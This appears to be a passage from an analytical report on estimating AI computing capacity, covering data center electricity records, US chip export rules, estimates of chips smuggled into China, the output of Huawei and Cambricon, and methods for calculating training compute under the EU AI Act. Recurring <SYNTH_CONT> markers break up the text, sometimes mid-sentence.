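The forecast was slightly too low, whereas a queue full of speculative requests would suggest one that was too high. But PJM made it only about half a year ahead, when most of the data centers that would be running in July must already have been open or nearly finished. The result supports using PJM's figures for the coming year, but it is weak evidence for the 2030 figures because uncommitted projects make up much more of the later totals.

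The comparison also doesn't give the realisation rate, the share of requested power that eventually becomes load. Calculating that rate would require following one year's requests until each had either become metered demand or disappeared. PJM invites utilities to submit this kind of evidence and uses 50% as a planning assumption when they don't, so it would be a mistake for modellers to cite the 50% as a measurement.

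### Estimates of electricity consumption

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of 47 GW and 55 GW. These figures cover all data centers, including those that store files and run ordinary websites.

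The IEA doesn't get its totals by adding up meter readings. It models consumption from the stock of servers and other equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, does the same for the United States in more detail. It starts with shipments of equipment, estimates how much is still in service, and adds the electricity for cooling and other overheads. In simplified form, for each type of equipment:

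electricity per year = number installed × average power × 8,760 hours × average PUE

At full load, 100,000 H100s need about 145 MW of IT power. If they draw 70% of that on average and the average PUE is 1.2, they use 1.07 TWh a year. The total is 0.91 TWh at 60% and 1.22 TWh at 80%, so the assumed average draw can change the estimate by a third even when the number of chips is known exactly.

Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. Servers with GPUs or similar chips used more than 40 TWh of this, so the AI share was probably around a quarter. There is no good reason to apply that share to the IEA's world total for 2025, because AI chips have spread quickly since 2023 and a disproportionate number of them are in the United States.

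PJM's meter data provide a rough check on Berkeley Lab's figure. PJM estimated that it had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025. If that is a share of power, the 8.2 GW in the four areas above would imply about 20 GW nationally, or 179 TWh over a year at constant load. The two figures are very close, but this is partly luck, because consumption must have grown after 2023, some of PJM's utilities supplied no actual figures, and average demand is lower than the peak.

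A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 American hyperscale data centers used about 82 TWh in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). That is an average of 9.4 GW in total, or 23 MW per data center. OpenAI's Abilene campus is designed for about 1.2 GW, so most of the 403 must be far smaller than the sites that AI developers announce, unless the study counted individual buildings.

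The estimates based on equipment shipments overlap with estimates of chip sales, which limits how well one can confirm the other. Meter readings from every data center would be better evidence, but the official survey in the Texas audit won't provide them. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to 461 data center projects that had requested at least 25 MW. Many of those sites may never open, so the answers will mostly describe plans. Response rates may also be low, because some Texas developers ignored an earlier state survey about water.

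### What the electricity records leave out

Grid records can miss data centers that generate their own power. Suppose a campus needs 1,000 MW and gets 600 MW from its own gas turbines. If the developer asks the grid for the other 400 MW, the queue shows less than half of the campus's demand. If it asks for 1,000 MW so that the grid can take over when the turbines fail, the queue shows the full demand, but the campus will normally draw only 400 MW from the grid. Texas now requires developers to disclose whether they plan to generate their own electricity (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). Elsewhere, researchers can look for turbines in permits and aerial photographs.

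The IEA and Berkeley Lab models don't have this weakness, because they count all the electricity servers use, whatever its source. But they have no list of individual sites to check, so they can't show which region has the missing load.

Neither kind of record includes the type of chip, which caused computing power per megawatt to vary more than threefold among Google's Nebraska campuses. The recorded megawatts may also include some that aren't used for AI, since grid operators have little reason to distinguish AI from other computing. ERCOT's pause, for example, applied equally to data centers and crypto mines.

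The data usually omit the tenant as well. ERCOT asks in its survey who owns and controls each project, but it will publish only combined results. PJM withheld the actual peak for the Baltimore area because all of it came from one customer. In November 2026, PJM proposed a registry of every user of 50 MW or more at a single location, which would give it a better record of existing demand. But a utility's customer is often a landlord, so even a public registry could leave out the companies that own and use the chips.

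## Export rules, trade records and the estimates for China

Grid operators don't record which chips a data center uses, but US export officials need to know, because what a company may sell to China depends on how powerful the chip is. Their rules set exact performance limits and sometimes cap volume, but they show only what companies may ship. Researchers use customs records to track actual shipments, and indictments and news reports to track smuggled chips. Estimates differ most for China, where even those of the biggest chip designer's output vary by a factor of four.

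### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H20 can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so 296 × 8 gives the same result. If a chip's results differ between number formats, the highest one counts.

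The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing another chip's TPP by that number gives its value in H100e, provided the TPP comes from 8-bit operations. The H20, for example, is equal to 0.15 H100e. The conversion fails for some newer chips because their TPP comes from 4-bit operations. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. But its 8-bit rate is much lower, so it counts as only about 2.5 H100e.

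### What the 2026 rule allows

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. According to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would approve sales of the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

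The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,830 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The B300, with a bandwidth of 8,000, meets neither. The Bureau considers applications to export qualifying chips from the United States to China and Macau case by case. It still presumes it will refuse applications for stronger chips, and for any of these chips that would reach China from a third country.

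The rule also limits an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. Nvidia could send China all of the roughly 700,000 H200s it held at the end of 2025 only if it had shipped at least 1.4 million to American customers. Applicants must give the Bureau the American total, but the rule doesn't require anyone to publish it. Epoch AI's estimates don't provide it either, because they count H100s and H200s together.

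An export licence doesn't guarantee a sale. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and sales didn't resume. The H200 also needed approval from both governments. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in mid-March 2026 that the company would restart H200 production for China after getting Chinese approval. But Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying, "In China, we have now dropped to zero". A forecaster who counted permitted exports as deliveries would have overestimated China's supply both times.

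The older rules made Nvidia's Chinese sales easier to estimate because they led Nvidia to design separate chips for China (the A800, H800 and H20). Epoch AI could work out those sales largely from the revenue of those models. The H200 is the same chip everywhere, so outsiders can't tell from its total revenue how many went to China. They will need a regional breakdown from Nvidia or a customs record.

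### When a ban reveals a stockpile

Companies rarely disclose how many unsold chips of one model they hold, but they may have to write down the value of the stock when a rule makes the chips hard to sell. Nvidia took such a write-down in April 2025, when the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. Epoch AI inferred from it that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s. That stock comes to roughly 90,000 to 105,000 H100e.

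Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports before the ban at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e each, that is about 1.5 million chips, so Nvidia's unsold H20s amounted to more than 40% of the number it had sold.

Converting a write-down into a number of chips requires the cost of making each chip, not its selling price, because companies normally value inventory at cost. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after the same controls stopped sales of its MI308, another chip for China. If each MI308 cost $5,000 to make, the charge would represent 160,000 chips. Dividing by a selling price of $12,500 would give 64,000. Both per-chip figures are assumptions, and even the count based on cost isn't a reliable estimate of finished chips, because such charges can include parts or orders that a company can no longer cancel.

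### What customs records can show

Exporters declare goods under standard product codes, but no international code covers only AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processors and controllers and another for servers and related machines. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first and $35 billion under the second. Nvidia's AI compute revenue was $38.9 billion in nearly the same year. The chip code is far too broad, since Nvidia's products would have made up only 13% of the total even if all of them had crossed a border under it. The server code seems too narrow, since its total was less than Nvidia's revenue alone. World Trade Atlas uses a wider group of codes but warns that these can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

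Trade records can also mislead. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip shipped to the mainland through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. The report also calculates that the United States needs net imports of about 15% of the world's chips to match its consumption. Its recorded chip imports were only $40 billion in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, computers and servers, which have their own trade codes.

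The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment before it can go to China, so H200s from Taiwan must enter the United States first. Anyone who measures American supply by total imports would count these chips, even though they leave again.

Epoch AI has tried to solve these problems by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the first results, published in October 2026: about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Unlike the ownership data, these shares are based on where the chips went, so chips in an American company's data center in Malaysia should count towards Malaysia.

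Customs records can also reveal possible smuggling when two countries report the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An importer in China has little reason to hide American chips, because selling them there isn't illegal, while an exporter in Malaysia who is evading US controls has a strong reason to hide them. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

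Freight and insurance can make an import worth more than the matching export, but not six times as much. A more plausible explanation is that some servers travelled through another port. China could have recorded them as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded the port as their destination. The gap is good evidence that something unusual happened, but it doesn't prove how many AI chips were in the shipments.

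### Estimating what smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with chips that disappeared from legal supply chains, and the other starts with chips for sale in China.

For the first method, Epoch AI listed alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90% of the computing power. In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, they say that most of the company's orders went to China, but they explicitly place only $510 million worth of the servers there.

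The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China, though the inventory gap doesn't show where they went. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

The estimate then has to account for false allegations and undetected smuggling:

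smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged 282,000 H100e reached China and investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total smuggled into China would be 564,000 H100e. A detection rate of 10% would raise the total to 1.4 million, and a rate of 80% would lower it to 176,000. These simplified results are close to Epoch AI's full simulation, which gives 530,000 with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can therefore explain most of the range. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

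The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with typical volumes of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 144,000. The full simulation allows for a few very large sellers, so its upper end is much higher. Its estimate for both years together is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

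Evidence on individual sellers is limited. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces. Sellers who disclosed their stock reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The report describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers could also have listed the same chips, and stock on a single day doesn't measure annual sales.

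Epoch AI combined its two methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the first. This makes the final interval narrower than either method's own interval, because a high result from one method can offset a low result from the other. But the two methods estimate the same quantity, and one of them may be wrong. If each simulated result had come from only one method, the interval would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. This wider range seems to reflect the evidence more fairly.

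Epoch AI compared its results with a CNAS estimate for 2024 and with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | H100e | 90% interval for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
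| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's chip count through 2025 is 23% higher than Zakaria's, but its estimate of computing power is 47% higher because it assumes more Blackwell chips. The three estimates confirm one another less than they seem to, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its seller method on CNAS's.

The Malaysian trade gap is more independent evidence. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion of servers would contain about 180,000 H100e. This is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, which is plausible for one route. Adding this figure to the alleged cases could count the same servers twice. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and trade data for diverted chips.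 It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it considers its count almost certainly too low.

On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the estimates for China in its ownership data, although Epoch AI still says in its FAQ that they are excluded. Adding 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips to the newer Chinese total would count them twice. They don't increase the world total, because Nvidia had already sold them to buyers outside China.

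### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Estimates for 2025 differ on the total and on the mix of two models, the 910B and the much stronger 910C. In the table, the H100e figures for the first three sources use the per-chip values implied by Epoch AI's estimate, about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | H100e |
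|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The investment research firm Bernstein estimates 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis but 30% less computing power, because it expects fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI chose a mix of chips closer to that of SemiAnalysis, whose estimate was far more detailed.

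The Commerce Department's figure is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests that the figure leaves out chips with foreign parts, which is plausible because most Ascends probably had them. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's output required about 550,000 dies in 2024 and about 1.46 million in 2025. The stockpile was large enough for both years, even if some packages failed. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei's production would have been much lower without these dies.

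A teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. If the department did exclude chips with foreign parts, its figure of 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 could both be roughly right. But this is an inference, because the department's figure is unexplained. The department also runs the export controls, and a low figure for Huawei makes them look effective.

The larger figures better show how much computing power China gained in 2025. The smaller figure, if it refers to wholly Chinese chips, is more useful for judging what Huawei could make after its foreign stocks run out. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, and breaks them down by the source of their memory.

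| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Forecasts for 2026 also depend on scope. Huawei's forecast output is 1.5 million chips in total, but about 990,000 with Chinese memory of any kind and only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. A reader who compares two forecasts without checking which chips each one covers could mistake a difference in scope for a sixfold disagreement.

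Huawei reportedly also expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but its revenue forecast fits that figure less well. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for about $20,000. At that price, the 320,000 units would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Either the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips, or it will keep many for its own cloud and record no chip sales for them.

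Estimates based on factory capacity need to allow more time between starting a wafer and finishing the chips for Huawei than for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, takes around eight months to turn a new wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, most chips from wafers that SMIC starts after April 2026 will be finished too late to count in the 2026 total.

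### Counting Cambricon's chips

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, up 201.57% from the year before. Epoch AI uses the report to separate the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip, from small "edge" chips for devices outside data centers:

1. Sales in 2024 were 117,436 ÷ 3.0157, or about 38,900 chips.
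2. About 25,000 of these were Siyuan 590s, which leaves 13,900 edge chips.
3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan, which would pay for about 7,200 chips at the same price.
5. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is weak. Epoch AI got the 25,000 from Cambricon's total production in 2024, which covers all its products. Cambricon sold more chips than it made that year, so the 13,900 could be chips of any type from existing stock. However, independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support Epoch AI's split, and the split has little effect on the final answer. The count for 2025 would rise by less than 7% if there were no edge chips and fall to about 103,000 if there were twice as many.

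The performance of the Siyuan 590 is less certain than the number sold. Public sources give three specifications for the chip, and each implies a different TPP.

| Published specification | TPP | H100e per chip | H100e for 110,200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 4,096 | 0.26 | 28,500 |
| TPP cited from Bernstein | 4,493 | 0.28 | 31,300 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 5,520 | 0.35 | 38,400 |

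The highest result is 35% above the lowest. Epoch AI uses the lowest, which fits reports that the chip has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. The 16-bit figure reportedly comes from a slide in a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, so it may be closer to the source, but a company has reason to present its chip favourably. All three results are well above the H20's TPP of 2,368, so by this measure the H20 was weaker than a chip China could already make.

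Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales. The target includes a newer model whose mass production wasn't due until the second half of the year.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's comparison with the alleged smuggling cases suggests that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives about 1.9 million, or a little over 9% of the world's cumulative sales. The interval for smuggling alone would put the total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Huawei's disputed output in 2025 could change the total by 400,000 to 500,000, and the choice of Cambricon specification by only 10,000.

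The ranking of suppliers also depends on smuggling. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. But it later estimated that 480,000 H100e, mostly Nvidia chips, were smuggled in 2025, compared with Huawei's 530,000 for the year. Adding 60,000 H100e from H20 sales in the quarter before the ban makes the two companies about even.

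Counting known data centers can't establish China's total AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from demand instead. It estimates how much computing China's AI services and training need, then divides by the share of the country's chips that are working at any moment. Its central assumption for that share is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. Changing the share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, which implies a central total of around 3.7 million. At 30%, the total would be about 2.5 million, which is within the range estimated from chip supplies. At 10%, it would be 7.4 million, several times what China's known suppliers and smugglers could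 plausibly have provided, unless the estimate describes a much later date.

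## Model cards and academic estimates of training compute

Estimating a country's computing power from demand, as ChinaTalk did for China, requires a figure for how much computation it takes to train a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish this number, or enough detail to calculate it, in a technical report or in the model card or system card released with the model. Many of the largest developers publish neither, so researchers have to estimate it from other available information.

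### Two formulas

The first formula uses the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

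The second formula uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method for companies that must estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act.

Both inputs to the first formula are easy to misread. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a developer trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times. The correct input is the 10 trillion tokens the model processed. Using the size of the dataset would underestimate training compute by a factor of 164.

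The parameter count can cause an error in the other direction. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, so the formula needs the number of active parameters, which are those used to process any one token.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, published nearly everything that both formulas need for its model DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

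6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. DeepSeek doesn't give a utilisation rate, so we can't use the second formula to get an independent total, only to find the utilisation at which the two formulas agree. If the H800 has the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 9.93 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. The first formula's total of 3.29 × 10²⁴ therefore implies a utilisation of 33%.

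The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training, which shapes how it answers users, took 5,000. Leaving out the hours for these two later stages gives a slightly better match.

| Hours counted | H800-hours | Peak speed assumed | Implied utilisation |
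|---|---|---|---|
| All official training | 2.788 million | 16-bit | 33% |
| Pre-training only | 2.664 million | 16-bit | 35% |
| Pre-training only | 2.664 million | 8-bit | 17% |

The last row matters because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, for part of the training. Because the training mixed number formats, the chips achieved between 17% and 35% of their peak speed. Multiplying the hours by the 8-bit peak and then by 35% would mistakenly double the estimate of training compute.

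Using total parameters instead of active ones would cause a much bigger error. The first formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would have required the chips to run at six times their 16-bit peak. Trying both formulas can expose errors like this even when neither formula is exact.

### Why the totals can differ

The first formula leaves out the extra arithmetic that relates tokens to one another in long texts, which is usually small for large models. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which adds operations the formula doesn't count. The true total is therefore probably a little above 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

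Failed runs affect only the hardware formula. When training goes wrong, a developer may return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the lost steps, which adds chip-hours without changing the number of tokens used to train the final model. DeepSeek says it never had to do this with V3. But its chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments, so the $5.6 million training cost it calculated at $2 per chip-hour is much less than the cost of developing the model.

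Choosing a utilisation rate is the main difficulty with the hardware formula. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% in its examples. That rate would give 4.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, about 50% more than the first formula gives.

The assumption can be far off, as in one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The first formula would give the same total only if the model had processed about 108 trillion tokens. Even with 36 trillion tokens, the largest number in any of the other examples, utilisation would have been only 16%. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours included work that the first formula doesn't cover.

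### Can outsiders trust DeepSeek's hours?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training compute figures. It compares them with the 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that performed about as well or worse. Llama took 11.1 times as many hours, which makes DeepSeek's figure look suspiciously low.

But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3 uses. If the two companies trained on similar numbers of tokens, the first formula predicts almost exactly the difference in hours that they reported, so DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to use its chips unusually well.

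DeepSeek's other figures are also consistent with each other. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take its 2,048 chips 54 days. This checks only the arithmetic, because all of these numbers come from DeepSeek.

The formulas are more useful for ruling out claims that are too low than for confirming claims. V3 would have needed about 920,000 GPU-hours even at the full 16-bit peak, or half that at the 8-bit peak, so a claim of 300,000 would have been impossible. But if DeepSeek had used twice the hours it reported, utilisation would have been 17% of the 16-bit peak, which is low but possible.

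### What the leading developers leave out

The same exercise isn't possible for most of the best-known models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of transparency. Nine indicators concern compute:

- the compute for the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long training took
- the number and type of chips, and who provided them
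- energy, carbon emissions and water
- how the company divides its compute among teams

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources used to build a model, which cover compute, training data, methods and cost. Midjourney and Mistral scored none. Naming the compute provider was the only one of the 34 indicators that a large majority satisfied. Nine of the 13 developers did so, and they could earn that point without publishing any figures on compute.

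These results cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were the companies' flagship models in May 2025. All three companies have since released newer models, whose system cards could contain more or less information.

The researchers probably didn't miss the figures for the older models. OpenAI and Google submitted their own reports, so they could point to anything they had published. Anthropic didn't, so the researchers searched its model cards, website and other public documents, and an AI agent searched separately. For each of the six companies checked this way, the agent found extra information on at most one of the 34 resource indicators.

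Model size is often missing too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. A company could disclose its model's size and still score zero, because the point for basic information requires several items at once. Anthropic isn't among the companies that scored zero, but it may have scored on another indicator without disclosing size.

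The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence of how much disclosure declined, because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Individual cases are clearer evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's model card and report for Gemini 2.5 came out significantly late.

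IBM did far better, with 95 points. That equals the sum of the highest scores in the index's three parts, so IBM must have earned all 34 points for resources. Its open model Granite 3.3 is therefore a good starting point for repeating the DeepSeek calculation on a model from 2025. However, some of the points may not stand for figures, because the researchers also gave a point when a developer said it lacked the information and named the company that had it.

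### Estimating undisclosed models

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training hours, researchers rely on spending reports, comparisons with other models and reasoning about what the company would have done. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), for example, concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5, but gives no FLOP estimate or uncertainty interval for either model.

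The conclusion is surprising because each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if that trend had continued.

Epoch AI attributes the break to a change in training methods. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more useful, particularly for models that reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

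In Epoch AI's example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model. The estimate of a tenfold saving on pre-training is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, so Epoch AI treats it as a rough guide.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have required more experiments, more time and more high-quality training data than OpenAI had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had a strong reason to release something soon. This is a plausible account of OpenAI's incentives, but it can't establish how many operations went into either model.

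The spending figures allow a rough estimate of training compute. At $2 per H100-hour, close to the price Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic's contracts at the end of 2024, $200 million would rent 100 million hours. At 35% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But in a footnote, Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. Using $500 million would raise the estimate to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rental price of $1.20 would raise both estimates by two-thirds.

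Inferring a model's compute from its release date would be even less reliable. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown 56-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet most of the best models released in that period, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The models with the most compute didn't always perform best.

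Epoch AI expects the decline to be temporary, and forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months at that rate, and any further growth would be expensive. Epoch AI acknowledges that limits on data or training tasks could slow this growth.

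### What EU regulators can see

The AI Act gives regulators access to some of the missing figures. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or certain other kinds of content. Stricter duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of expecting it to, and state the estimated compute and how the estimate was made. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 10²⁵ threshold.

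Under the Commission's guidelines, providers count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data towards the 10²⁵ threshold, even if they discard most of that data. They can leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. When a small model learns from a larger one, they count the computation used to generate the larger model's answers, if these aren't public, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Two months after the guidelines came out, Epoch AI used a similar case to illustrate how hard training compute is to define.

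The Commission only requires estimates to be accurate to within 30%, so if a developer reports 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so readers can't work out from the reported figure alone how many chip-hours the training took.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out the details in its *Model Documentation Form*. The amount of detail depends on the recipient.

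| Information | AI Office (part of the Commission) | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | None |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | None |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days | A range | None |
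| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | None |

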